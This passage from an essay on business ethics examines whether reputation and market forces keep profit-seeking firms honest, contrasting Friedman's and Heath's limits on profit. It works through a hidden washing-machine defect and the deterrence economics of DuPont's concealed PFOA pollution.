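*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) works out what price would keep such a firm honest. Suppose a firm sells 10 units a year. A good unit costs 10 to make, and a poor imitation costs 6. Customers cannot tell the two apart before use, but they never come back after one bad purchase. Selling imitations for a year saves the firm 4 on each unit, so G is 40.

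At a price of 10, an honest firm earns no extra profit and has no reason to stay honest. At a price of 11, it earns an extra 10 a year. If the interest rate is 25 percent, that income is worth 40, which just equals the gain from cheating. At 5 percent, a price of 10.20 is enough, because an extra 2 a year is also worth 40. The extra charge works like a bond, money that people forfeit if they break their word. Customers pay for it a little at a time, and the firm forfeits all future instalments if it cheats.

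A rival could offer the same product for 10, but customers who understand the rival's position would expect an imitation, since at that price it has no premium to lose. To tell whether a price includes a premium, customers need some idea of what a good unit costs to make.

Unusually high profits from the premium would attract more firms. Firms can compete for the premium by spending money on things that would be worthless if customers deserted them, such as a sign with the firm's name on it. A van would not serve this purpose as well, because another business could use it and it would keep most of its value. In the example, a firm that has spent 40 on making its name known needs 10 a year to earn a 25 percent return on that spending. Its premium now repays the earlier cost, so it no longer makes unusual profits overall, but it would still lose the premium by cheating. For this reason Klein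 and Leffler regard advertising spending as a sign that a firm is likely to keep its promises. An advertisement can therefore reassure customers even if it tells them nothing about the product.

Customers pay extra for honesty secured in this way, and some can't afford it. In the example, someone who values a good unit at 10.50 won't buy it at 11, although it costs only 10 to make. If customers could see that a firm's good character would keep it from ever cheating, the firm wouldn't need the bond and could charge 10, which would let it sell to that person as well.

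### Instrumental stakeholder theory

Workers, suppliers and lenders also have to trust firms. *Corporate Purpose* (Spamann and Fisher 2022) explains why contracts alone can't protect them. An employee who moves to another city for a job can't write into a contract everything a fair employer would do over a twenty-year career. A client may be unable to judge financial advice even after following it. A lender's claim is worth less if the firm later takes risks that the loan agreement didn't cover. People who fear that a firm will exploit such gaps will demand better terms or stay away.

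Instrumental stakeholder theory holds that a firm can profit by treating these people well. In *The Stakeholder Theory of the Corporation* (1995), Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston distinguished this claim from a description of how managers treat stakeholders, and from the moral claim that stakeholders' interests matter in their own right. They considered the moral claim fundamental and thought the evidence for the instrumental one was still inadequate. In *Instrumental Stakeholder Theory*, published the same year, Thomas Jones gave the instrumental claim a fuller economic basis. Firms spend a lot of money on finding reliable partners, negotiating detailed contracts, checking on people and going to court. A firm that its partners trust can save some of this money, and so can the partners. Jones concluded that trustworthy firms should have a competitive advantage over opportunistic ones.

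Spamann and Fisher point out that repeated dealing already gives workers and customers some protection. A firm that fails to pay wages this month will find few workers next month, and a customer who buys only once can still warn others.

Reputation protects other people less. Shareholders may put in their money once, early in the firm's life, and have no contractual right to be paid. Spamann and Fisher argue that shareholders therefore depend more on governance rights, such as the power to elect the board, than on the firm's incentive to keep a good reputation. People who never deal with the firm have less to withhold from it, and reputation did not stop DuPont from concealing the health effects of its Teflon production for decades. Spamann and Fisher also describe a company whose only asset is an oil well, which will make more money by pumping than by closing the well, even if pumping is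 harmful and the public disapproves.

### The trouble with calculated honesty

Jones's theory has an internal difficulty. Trust saves money because partners can stop checking on each other. But if a supplier is honest only while G ≤ π/r, a sensible buyer has to monitor all three quantities, including whether the supplier is in financial trouble, whether it plans to leave the market, and whether a fault in this batch would ever be discovered. Heath describes a player who cooperates conditionally but cheats whenever this won't make others less willing to cooperate in future. A firm that seeks only profit is such a player, and once its partners know this, they have to start checking again.

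Spamann and Fisher accept that a firm may therefore "maximize profits by not trying to do so". They suggest that a culture of real dedication to customers and workers makes exploitation harder, because employees might rebel or resign rather than take part. If outsiders can tell this dedication from marketing, they will offer the firm better terms. This closely resembles Gauthier's argument for becoming a conditional cooperator, which also requires that others can recognise a sincere commitment. Spamann and Fisher add that a culture of not pushing people too hard can turn into one of not pushing anyone at all, leaving the firm slack.

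It is unclear how a corporation could perform the egoist's last act of making itself honest. A person who becomes honest may find it hard to go back, but a company can have new managers within a year, and its shareholders can elect directors who reconsider every promise. Changing who controls the firm, or who keeps the profit, may bind it better. Hospitals and financial institutions often operate as non-profits or as mutuals, which belong to their customers, and Spamann and Fisher suggest that this reassures people who cannot tell whether an expensive service is necessary. Henderson (2023), in *Moral Firms?*, mentions the drug company Novo Nordisk, whose controlling shareholder is a foundation with a long-term social purpose. But firms that bind themselves in these ways are no longer fully the profit-only firms that the theory was meant for.

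It is easier for a firm to pretend to have a higher purpose than to have one. Spamann and Fisher know of no firm, apart from private investment funds, that openly says its only goal is to make money for shareholders. In 2019 The We Company, which rented out shared offices under the name WeWork, told prospective investors that its mission was "to elevate the world's consciousness". Spamann and Fisher contrast this with a book about the company, in which the main mission seemed to be enriching the founder. If every firm claims a higher purpose, the claim gives customers no reason to trust one firm over another.

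Firms may need to lose money to be believed. Henderson describes how Erik Osmundsen left private equity to run Norsk Gjenvinning, a Norwegian waste company, because he wanted to reduce greenhouse gas emissions through recycling. When he found that companies in the industry were cutting costs by dumping waste illegally, he announced that his company would obey the law, invest heavily in recycling and raise its prices to pay for this. Half of his senior staff resigned, many customers left, and he and his family needed police protection. The investors stayed because they thought the strategy might give the company a long-term advantage, and some customers stayed because they wanted to protect their own brands. The remaining employees found new methods that cut costs considerably, and the company is now one of the largest recycling firms in Scandinavia.

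The case shows that such a change can succeed, but a company that took the same losses and went bankrupt would make a less attractive example. The participants' motives were also mixed, since Osmundsen cared about the climate while his investors apparently expected to earn their money back. Like spending on advertising, visible losses show that a firm expects to be in business long enough to recover them. They help partners tell a patient firm from an impatient one, but are less useful for telling a sincere firm from a patient one that has calculated that sincerity is profitable.

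### Does good conduct raise profits?

Hundreds of studies have compared firms' financial performance with their social performance, which usually means some mixture of environmental record, treatment of workers, charitable giving and absence of scandals. Joshua Margolis, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and James Walsh combined 251 of these studies in *Does It Pay to Be Good... And Does It Matter?* (2009). The average correlation was 0.13 and the median 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The relationship was even weaker in the 106 studies from the most recent decade covered.

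A correlation of 0.13 means that differences in social performance statistically account for less than 2 percent of the differences in financial performance. If both measures follow a bell curve, a firm in the top half for social performance has about a 54 percent chance of being in the top half for financial performance. A manager deciding whether to tell customers about a defect could learn very little from the correlation.

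More optimistic claims often rely on an earlier meta-analysis, *Corporate Social and Financial Performance* (2003), by Marc Orlitzky, Frank Schmidt and Sara Rynes. It found an average correlation of 0.18 across 52 studies, which rose to 0.36 after correction for measurement error. Such corrections are reasonable in principle, since random errors make correlations look weaker, but here they account for half of the final figure. The relationship was also stronger in studies that measured social performance by reputation. People who rate a firm's reputation often know how profitable it is, and may think better of successful firms in general.

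Even a strong correlation would not show that responsible conduct raises profits. Profitable firms can afford to give more to charity and install cleaner equipment, and competent managers may both avoid scandals and earn high profits. Abagail McWilliams and Donald Siegel found in 2000 that the apparent financial benefit of social responsibility disappeared once they took account of spending on research, which tends to be higher in firms that are both responsible and profitable.

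Share prices can also mislead. Suppose that a share pays 5 a year and costs 50, a return of 10 percent. If ethical investors like the company and bid the price up to 62.50, existing owners gain 25 percent, and a researcher studying those years would conclude that good companies reward their shareholders. But the company's profit hasn't changed, so new buyers receive only 8 percent. Spamann and Fisher use this reasoning to argue that investors who favour good companies must eventually accept lower returns, even if returns look high while ethical investing is spreading.

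Henderson reads the overall evidence more favourably. She writes that there is no evidence that pursuing social goals reduces performance on average, and that studies with better measures often find a positive correlation. She attributes this to the greater trust, motivation and sense of common direction in firms with a sincere purpose. Spamann and Fisher describe the data supporting theories about corporate purpose as "virtually none", and consider the likely effects too subtle for most studies to detect. They note that even giving employees board seats, which many people consider radical, has hardly any detectable effect. These views are compatible, because a lack of evidence that good conduct reduces profits does not show that it increases them.

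In *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (2015), Caroline Flammer compared American companies whose shareholders narrowly approved a proposal on social responsibility with companies whose shareholders narrowly rejected one. The outcome of such a close vote is largely a matter of chance, so the two groups should otherwise be similar, which makes it easier to tell whether the proposals caused any difference in performance. Share prices rose when a proposal passed, and the companies' accounts later showed better performance. But most such proposals fail by a wide margin, and the result may not hold for changes that shareholders firmly oppose.

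We would also expect a small average if firms were already calculating well. Each would improve its conduct until further improvement stopped raising its profits. That point would be higher for a food brand with loyal customers than for a trader who never sees the same buyer twice, so the trader could behave worse and be just as profitable.

Margolis and colleagues found generally weak results, with one clear exception that firms suffered financially when their misdeeds came to light. This fits the theory of reputation well, but researchers can study only discovered misdeeds. A firm that cheats without getting caught keeps the money and counts as honest in the data, which makes honesty look more profitable than it is.

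## Which moral rules a profit-seeking firm must obey

A firm can make money by harming people who never deal with it, or by selling goods with faults that its customers will never trace. Competition and reputation do little to prevent either. Milton Friedman and the philosopher Joseph Heath both hold that firms should seek profit only within certain rules, but Heath's rules are stricter, and a firm that seeks only profit often has no reason to follow them.

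### Three ways profit and benefit come apart

The first welfare theorem links profit to benefit only under conditions that real markets often fail to meet. The failures that matter most for firms' conduct are harm to third parties, hidden information and market power.

External harm is harm that a firm does to other people without paying for it. Suppose again that customers buy 20 − P units of a product each year. Firms can make it for 6 a unit if they dump their waste in a river, or for 8 if they treat the waste first. Dumping harms people downstream by 5 per unit, so treatment is worth the extra cost of 2. But a firm that treats its waste can't match the price of one that dumps, so competition pushes the price down to 6 and leads every firm to dump. Customers then buy 14 units and gain 98, while people downstream lose 70. If all the firms treated their waste, customers would buy 12 units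 and gain 72, and people downstream would lose nothing.

Hidden information lets a seller profit from a buyer's mistake. People normally buy something only if they expect it to be worth more to them than the price, but they can be wrong about what they are getting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beech-Nut sold a drink in the 1980s that it advertised as "100% apple juice" but that contained no juice.

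Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price above the competitive level. In the earlier example, a lack of rivals let a firm charge 13 for a product that cost 6 to make, and the combined gain of the firm and its customers was 73.5 rather than 98.

### Friedman's doctrine

*A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970) claims that only people can have responsibilities. A corporation is an artificial person and may have artificial responsibilities, but the duties of "business" must be the duties of the people who run it. A corporate executive is an employee of the owners, and his duty in that role is to run the company as they wish. Usually they want to make as much money as possible, but if they have founded a hospital or a school, they have a different aim and he should pursue that instead. As a private person, the executive may also have duties to his family, church or country. He may spend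 his own income on them, refuse to work for certain companies, or resign.

Friedman then compares social spending by managers to taxation. Suppose an executive holds down prices to fight inflation, or hires long-term unemployed people instead of better-qualified applicants. The money has to come from shareholders through lower returns, customers through higher prices, or workers through lower wages. The executive has in effect taxed these people and decided how to spend the proceeds. Friedman objects that taxing and spending are tasks for governments, where elections, legislatures and courts control both. Shareholders choose an executive to serve their interests, which gives him no authority to act as a public official.

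He also doubts that the executive would do the job well. Someone who knows how to make and sell a product may have no idea whether holding down its price will reduce inflation or just cause a shortage. If the executive tries anyway, shareholders may fire him and customers may leave. Friedman replies to people who think social problems are too urgent to wait for politics that they have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and now want to get their way undemocratically. He does not object to a sole proprietor who gives up profit for a good cause, since that person is spending his own money.

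Much of what companies call social responsibility is profitable. A company that employs much of a small town may attract better workers by improving the town. Friedman accepts such spending but calls the moral language around it "hypocritical window dressing". He admits that he can't consistently ask executives to stop using that language when it pays, because that would be asking them to exercise social responsibility.

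Elrick and Thies point out that the slogan "the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits" appears in those exact words only in the headline of Friedman's 1970 essay. The essay ends with a longer sentence from his book *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), which permits a firm to seek profit only while it "stays within the rules of the game", meaning "open and free competition without deception or fraud". Earlier in the essay, he says the firm must follow the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ...". Beech-Nut therefore broke these rules with its juice, and rivals who secretly agree to fix prices presumably break them too.

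Friedman argues that an executive should not spend other people's money on pollution control beyond what the law requires or the company's own interest justifies. He treats pollution as a matter for government. On this view, an executive who can legally save money by dumping waste in a river should do so unless ethical custom forbids it. Custom might well forbid poisoning the neighbours' water, but he doesn't explain in his essay how to tell what custom requires. An executive who had to work that out would be making the kind of moral judgement Friedman wanted to keep out of the job. His defence of markets also fits pollution badly. He praises an ideal market because all cooperation in it is voluntary and benefits everyone who takes part, but the people downstream did not agree to have waste dumped in their water.

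According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics argue that shareholders own only their shares, not the firm, and others that managers never promised to run the firm solely for shareholders. Most writers who think managers should put shareholders first now appeal to efficiency rather than ownership. They argue, for example, that managers with a single measurable goal have less opportunity to serve their own interests.

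The comparison with taxes also holds only if the firm was entitled to the profit it gave up. An employee who returns a customer's lost wallet isn't taxing the shareholders, even though they would be richer if he had kept the money for the company. Friedman's argument about employees and owners doesn't settle which profits a firm is entitled to.

### Heath's market failures approach

Heath proposes a test for which moral rules a firm must obey in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). Competition allows people to treat one another in ways that would seem harsh elsewhere. For example, a baker may take all of a neighbour's customers and put him out of work. Heath thinks this permission needs a justification, and he finds it in the efficiency that the first welfare theorem describes.

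Firms are free to seek profit only in ways that serve the purpose of competition. A firm defeats that purpose when it profits from damage it doesn't pay for, from its customers' ignorance or from a lack of rivals. Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, sum up the duty as "Do not exploit market failures." Heath does not base these rules on rights or fairness, according to *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

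Heath compares this restraint to sportsmanship. A footballer may try to beat the other team but shouldn't fake an injury to get an opponent sent off, even if the referee would believe it. Heath thinks market regulation and business ethics both exist mainly to prevent market failures. But he calls the law "a somewhat blunt instrument", because legislators may know too little to write a good rule, or the rule may cost more to enforce than it saves. He argues that even where the law doesn't require it, firms should behave as if they were in a perfectly competitive market.

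| Market failure | Limit on profit in Friedman's essay | Limit on profit in Heath's approach |
|---|---|---|
| External harm | Whatever law and ethical custom forbid | Minimise the harm, even if it is legal |
| Hidden information | No deception or fraud | Reduce the customer's disadvantage |
| Market power | Open and free competition | Compete only through price and quality, and don't seek tariffs |

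### A lawful product with a hidden defect

Suppose a company discovers that a seal in its washing machines usually fails in the fourth year, just after the guarantee runs out. No law requires the company to tell anyone. The machine costs 350 to make and sells for 450. Buyers expect it to last eight years, which would make it worth 500 to them, but with the weak seal it is worth only 300. A better seal would add 40 to the cost.

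| | Company's profit | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak seal, buyer not told | 100 | −150 | −50 |
| Better seal | 60 | 50 | 110 |

With the weak seal, the company makes a machine that costs more than it is worth and relies on buyers not to notice. If it told buyers the truth, no one would pay more than 300, and it would have to fit the better seal or stop production.

Friedman's rules would forbid the company to claim that the machine will last eight years, but it is less clear that they forbid silence. Philosophers disagree about silence too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Carson derives the duties of salespeople from the golden rule. He concludes that they must not lie and must answer questions fully, but he is undecided whether they must volunteer that a product is defective. On Heath's approach, the company must tell buyers or replace the seal,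 because its extra 40 per machine depends on their ignorance. If the fault could injure someone, the company might owe more. On one view, manufacturers should pay for injuries even when they have taken care and given full warning, and American law has moved in that direction.

A company might replace the seal to protect its reputation, but this reason is weak because people rarely buy washing machines and few can tell a bad seal from ordinary wear. Heath's rule applies even if no customer will ever find out. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* cites John Corvino's similar point that the "morality pays" argument fails exactly where business ethics is most needed.

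This company benefits from other sellers' honesty whether or not it is honest itself, and its own restraint has almost no effect on the economy as a whole. So even if every company benefits from an economy in which sellers are honest, that gives this one little reason to be honest. It is in the same position as an egoist in Gauthier's coin game.

So a firm that always follows Heath's rule can't be doing so only for profit. It has to treat the purpose of competition, or the interests of its customers, as a reason in its own right. Instrumental moral agency provides no such reason, so the reason has to come from somewhere else, such as the consciences of the engineers who know about the seal. Otherwise, somebody has to change the company's incentives.

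### Can firms follow the rule, and is it enough?

In the river example, a firm that treated its waste while its rivals dumped theirs would soon have no customers. Heath accepts that a real firm would be "quickly eliminated from the marketplace" if it were the only one to follow all his rules. He replies that other firms' wrongdoing doesn't cancel the firm's duty, though it may excuse a failure to comply.

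An excuse is weaker than a permission. Someone who lies under threat has an excuse but should still tell the truth once the threat has passed. Similarly, a firm that dumps waste to survive should welcome a law that makes all its rivals treat theirs. Wagner-Tsukamoto's bystander who can't swim, by contrast, has no duty at all. Heath's position seems more convincing for harmful conduct, because a firm can always stop dumping, even if it then has to close. Firms may also exaggerate the threat to their survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions companies that improved conditions for sweatshop workers without serious financial loss.

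Endörfer and Larue raise a different difficulty. Well-meaning firms may not know what efficiency requires. The efficient amount of pollution is often more than zero, because people downstream might accept some of it in return for cheaper goods or compensation. To find the right amount, a firm would need to know how much each of them minds, but only a perfectly working market has prices that would reveal this. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, also argues that Heath's approach doesn't carry over to real conditions. Lipsey and Lancaster's result about partly corrected markets adds to the difficulty.

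Heath replies that perfect efficiency doesn't matter from day to day, because each voluntary exchange makes both sides better off. Endörfer and Larue answer that a monopolist's customers are also better off than if they had bought nothing, so this reply gives no reason to condemn the monopolist's price. They would replace Heath's rule with a narrower one, under which firms should not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, or exploit market failures that they can foresee will cause significant harm.

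The problem of knowledge is serious for pollution but much less so for the washing machine, because the company knows what its customers don't. Heath's version handles this case better than the narrower rule, which might even allow what the company did if losing 150 doesn't count as significant harm.

Another objection is that efficiency leaves out justice. In an example from Endörfer and Larue, Ann grows red apples and Bob grows blue ones in a perfectly competitive market. Blue apples come into fashion, the price of red ones collapses, and Ann, who has no savings, starves. Nobody has polluted, hidden anything or held a monopoly, so nobody has broken Heath's rules.

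Heath replies that the benefits of competition as a whole outweigh the harm to its losers, and that governments can redistribute wealth through taxes. Endörfer and Larue answer that redistribution takes from some people to give to others. If markets are acceptable only with redistribution, Heath can't assume that the combination benefits everyone. *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures* (Blunden 2022) discusses Abraham Singer's proposal to give managers duties based on equality as well as efficiency. Heath leaves equality out because redistribution always has losers, which makes it more controversial than efficiency. Friedman's worry also counts somewhat against Singer's proposal, since nobody elected managers to decide who should have more.

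But governments don't always help the people markets leave out. In the late 1970s, the drug company Merck was developing a treatment for parasites in livestock when it learned that a version of the drug might treat river blindness in people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Merck expected development to cost hundreds of millions of dollars and knew that most patients were too poor to pay. It still developed the drug and gave it away. Heath's rules didn't require this, and Friedman's doctrine counts against it unless the shareholders approved or the company expected to benefit in some other way.

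### Owners who want more than money

Friedman told managers to follow the owners' wishes, which he assumed were usually about money. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, consider shareholders who also care about how their company affects other people. Such shareholders may be worse off when the company maximizes its market value.

Suppose that a mining company can save 2 million by dumping waste in a lake, and that cleaning the lake afterwards would cost 10 million. Shareholders who want a clean lake would do much better to stop the company from dumping than to receive the savings as dividends and spend five times as much on the cleanup. Friedman would let the company make its money and let the shareholders spend their dividends as they like. That works for a gift to a museum, which shareholders can make as easily as the company can,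 but not when the company can prevent a harm more cheaply than anyone can repair it, or when nobody can repair it.

Hart and Zingales therefore propose that companies follow their investors' preferences, which shareholders could express by voting on company policy. In *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), they use this idea to explain why some shareholders press companies to take actions that may reduce their market value. In slides from 2019, also titled *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Zingales asks whether Dick's Sporting Goods should stop selling guns, and whether Marathon Oil should stop flaring gas, even if this costs shareholders money.

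The proposal keeps Friedman's view that managers work for the owners, but it lets the owners' moral concerns shape what the company does. The owners may not have any, though. If most of the mining company's shareholders don't care about the lake, the company will still dump its waste there, and people who live by the lake but own no shares have no vote.

In *When Is Corporate Social Responsibility Theft?*, Packard, Mendenhall and Terjesen (2025) argue that a public company's spending on social causes "remains theft, even if a majority votes for it". They argue that only individuals act and have moral duties, and that individuals disagree about which causes are worth supporting. A company that spends money on a cause therefore takes it from people who would have spent it differently. Shareholders delegate decisions about business strategy to managers, but not moral decisions, and a majority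 may give away only its own share of the profits. They accept that a private owner may spend as he likes, and that a public company may adopt a moral stance that its customers will pay for.

This argument works best against corporate donations. Packard and colleagues define social responsibility as activity unrelated to the firm's economic activities, but treating waste or replacing a weak seal is part of how a company makes its product. The company cannot avoid deciding whether to do these things, and if it dumps waste to raise profits, it also imposes a moral choice on shareholders who object. Packard and colleagues accept that some business strategies involve unavoidable moral judgements. They also assume that the money rightfully belongs to the shareholders or others with a claim on the firm, and Heath would deny this about the profit from the weak seal.

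### Conduct excused in firms but condemned in persons

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) argues that corporations are artificial agents that already exist among us, though they are not persons. People who rely on the invisible hand find it acceptable for a corporation to treat human beings as instruments to use or obstacles to remove. The same behaviour, he writes, "would be considered reprehensible, even immoral, for individual human beings". Society restrains selfish people partly by making them feel shame and guilt, and Kuipers doubts that a corporation can feel either.

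Heath's approach can explain part of this double standard. People also excuse individuals who compete hard. Nobody expects a self-employed plumber to turn down work so a rival can have it, but most people would condemn him for hiding a leak. The excuse seems to apply to anyone who competes, and it covers taking customers from a rival much better than deceiving or poisoning people. Competition therefore wouldn't justify excusing a large company for hiding a fault that we would condemn the plumber for hiding.

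Kuipers wants corporations to accept responsibilities beyond the law, but he argues mainly that doing so serves their long-term self-interest. Responsible firms may create a more prosperous society, in which they do better too. This argument is also instrumental, and it gives the washing-machine company no reason to replace its seal.

### Firms that help to write the rules

Friedman's doctrine relies on governments to deal with pollution, but companies can influence what governments do. Kuipers notes that a corporation concerned only with avoiding punishment may lobby to change the law, or treat penalties as a cost of doing business. If a safety rule costs a company 10 million a year and 1 million of lobbying would get the rule repealed, the lobbying is very profitable.

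Friedman's requirement of open competition seems to exclude lobbying for a tariff, though he doesn't discuss this in the essay. It doesn't obviously exclude lobbying against a pollution law, which needn't involve fraud or keep out rivals. His argument then oddly implies that an executive who gives up profit to protect a river is taking over the government's role, while one who spends company money to persuade the government not to protect it is doing his job. Zingales uses lobbying by the investor Carl Icahn as a test case, and asks whether Icahn should abstain even if this reduces value.

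Under Heath's rules, firms should neither exploit nor create market failures. This excludes lobbying for tariffs and, it seems, for the freedom to pollute. But people disagree about which political favours are harmful. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a subsidy for corn might protect a country's food supply, and a tariff on steel might help it in a war. Legislators also need to hear from firms how a proposed law would affect them. They would lose this information if all lobbying were banned, but if the rule forbids only harmful lobbying, each company has to judge whether its own lobbying is harmful.

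Even honest lobbying gives companies more influence than most citizens have. When Indiana passed a religious freedom law that seemed to let employers discriminate against gay and transgender people, Salesforce and Angie's List cancelled plans to expand there and threatened to leave. The legislature quickly announced that the law gave employers no such freedom. Many people liked the result, but an ordinary resident who threatened to leave would have changed nothing. Companies sometimes write the rules themselves. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 garment workers, the multinational companies that bought from the country's factories introduced new building codes and a system to enforce them. The new rules were stricter, but Bangladeshi voters hadn't chosen them.

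*Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* concludes that people should stop appealing to companies' consciences and treat corporate duties as political. Governments once granted corporate charters only to organisations that served the public, and could revoke them. The article suggests that appeals to business ethics became popular partly because this control had disappeared, and some supporters of business ethics openly recommend it as a way to avoid regulation. On this view, organisations built to pursue profit respond to moral demands only when law or public opinion backs those demands. Citizens should therefore decide democratically what they want from corporations and write it into law. They could ask for more than morality requires of individuals, such as help repairing roads or picking up litter.

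This approach avoids much of Friedman's objection, since he accepts the law as a limit on profit. It also protects the lone firm on the river, because the law would bind its rivals too, and it doesn't require corporations to be moral agents. But the law is too general to anticipate every weak seal, and companies will lobby over political duties as they do over other laws. Citizens and officials have to want clean rivers enough to resist that pressure, even when giving in would pay them better.

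## How penalties work on firms, and when harm still pays

Wagner-Tsukamoto's self-interested firm obeys a costly rule only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. Such a firm also has to consider how likely it is to pay the penalty, and when, so even a very large fine may have little effect if it is unlikely or decades away.

### The deterrence condition

Economists usually follow Gary Becker, who in 1968 modelled crime as a comparison between the offender's gain and the expected penalty. A firm that seeks only profit does harm when

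B > pL/(1 + r)^t,

where B is the firm's gain, L is the penalty, p is the chance of having to pay it, t is the number of years until payment, and r is the interest rate at which the firm weighs future money.

Suppose a firm that causes harm today has an even chance of paying a $1 billion penalty in 30 years, and discounts future money at 8 percent a year. The expected penalty is $500 million. Money invested at 8 percent grows about tenfold in 30 years, so that penalty is equivalent to about $50 million today. If the firm can gain more than that today, causing the harm is profitable.

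The size of the harm matters to the firm only through L, for instance when a court orders the firm to compensate its victims. In the example, a firm that gained $60 million by causing $1 billion of damage would come out ahead, even if it expected to pay full compensation whenever it lost in court. To make the firm weigh the full cost of the damage, the court would have to charge about $20 for every dollar of harm.

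Punishing the firm sooner can deter it more than punishing it more reliably. If the firm were certain to pay after 30 years, the penalty's expected present value would be about $100 million. If it still had an even chance of escaping the penalty but would otherwise pay after 15 years, that value would be $158 million.

### What DuPont knew

The chemical company DuPont faced a choice of this kind in 1984. Shapira and Zingales, in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026), reconstruct it from internal documents that DuPont later had to hand over in court. The company used the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make the non-stick coating Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the air, into the Ohio River and into landfills, from which it leached into wells.

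By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 a company doctor noticed raised liver enzymes in workers' blood, and in 1979 the company's laboratory reported that the chemical killed dogs. By then DuPont also knew that PFOA does not break down in the environment and builds up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported birth defects in rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA, and two had defects in their eyes and nostrils. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or people living nearby.

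In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from the surrounding area and found PFOA in it. That May, the heads of the company's business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. They expected the legal and medical departments to favour stopping. A memo of the meeting dismisses this view because those departments "have no incentive to take any other position" (quoted in an earlier version of Shapira and Zingales, 2017). The executives carried on as before, and DuPont later more than doubled its production.

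The documents do not show that anyone at the meeting consciously decided to harm people. The memo records a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard, although it omits important findings. But DuPont also avoided learning more. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

An independent panel of scientists linked the emissions to six conditions, including kidney cancer, testicular cancer and thyroid disease. Of the 70,000 people who had drunk the contaminated water, 3,500 had been diagnosed with at least one of these conditions by 2012, though some would have fallen ill anyway. DuPont stopped using PFOA in 2013.

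### Did the pollution pay?

According to the 1984 memo, an incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and about $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales put the present value of these costs at $18.8 million. They estimate that the pollution after 1984 did $369 million of damage to people's health, also in 1984 values. The 2017 version of their paper put the damage at $350 million. Both damage estimates are deliberately low, because they cover only the six conditions in the communities nearest the plant and leave out damage to the environment. If the incinerator had stopped the pollution, it would have prevented almost $20 of harm for every dollar it cost.

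DuPont told a court in 2017 that it had rejected the incinerator because burning PFOA might release another toxic chemical. But DuPont had cited cost as a reason in its own documents, which also included detailed plans for preventing such a release.

The company eventually paid about $1.1 billion. In 2005 it settled a class action for a reported $107 million and agreed to fund around $350 million of medical monitoring and research. It also paid the US Environmental Protection Agency $16.5 million for failing to disclose what it knew. In 2017 it settled the remaining 3,500 lawsuits for $670 million. Shapira and Zingales discount these payments at 9.8 percent, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984, which makes them worth about $100 million at the time of the meeting.

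Spending $18.8 million to avoid a possible loss of $100 million is worthwhile only if the chance of the loss is above about 19 percent. This break-even figure is the same in both versions of the study. Giving up PFOA altogether would have risked profits with a present value of about $1.1 billion, so a profit-seeking company would have kept using it even if punishment had been certain.

Shapira and Zingales think the executives could reasonably have put the chance of punishment well below 19 percent, because DuPont was caught only through a series of accidents:

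- A farming family called the Tennants, whose cattle had died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill, found a lawyer through a family connection. The lawyer, Robert Bilott, normally defended chemical companies and knew what to look for in their files.
- DuPont's managers and lawyers had not realised that their private emails would stay on company servers, where the other side could search them.
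- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people exposed to a dangerous substance claim the cost of medical checks without proving that they were ill.
- Bilott's team spent settlement money on paying residents $400 each to give blood and answer questions, which produced an unusually large study of PFOA's effects.

If these four events were independent and each had an even chance, all four would happen only about 6 percent of the time. This calculation is the weakest part of the argument. In the 2017 version, Shapira and Zingales concede that Bilott's talent may have contributed to the last two, in which case the events weren't independent. The executives also had to consider every way the truth might come out, and the total chance of exposure was higher than the chance of the particular sequence that occurred.

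Better evidence comes from a 1991 EPA amnesty for chemical companies that had failed to report risks. The companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. So companies had been withholding reports on a large scale, and most had apparently avoided penalties.

The 19 percent figure also depends on other assumptions. The $100 million is the 1984 value of the whole series of payments, much of which was due in 2005, although Shapira and Zingales sometimes describe it as the 1984 value of $1 billion paid in 2017. A single payment of $1 billion in 2017 would have been worth only about $46 million in 1984. They also leave out any penalties after 2017 and any damage to DuPont's reputation, both of which would strengthen the case for the incinerator. But they assume that an incinerator would have saved DuPont from all the later penalties, although the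 company had already been polluting for more than thirty years. The incinerator might even have drawn attention to that earlier pollution.

The table applies their interest rate to some alternatives. The payment in 2025 is hypothetical.

| Assumption | 1984 value of the penalties avoided | Chance of punishment above which the incinerator pays |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | $100 million | 19% |
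| DuPont makes a single payment of $1 billion in 2017 | $46 million | 41% |
| The incinerator prevents only half of the penalties | $50 million | 38% |
| DuPont pays another $2 billion in 2025 | $143 million | 13% |
| DuPont makes all the original payments ten years earlier | $255 million | 7% |
| DuPont makes all the original payments twenty years earlier | $650 million | 3% |

Shapira and Zingales give $746 million and 2.5 percent for the last row. This doesn't match their own interest rate, but the error makes little difference. Earlier punishment would have made the incinerator a much better investment.

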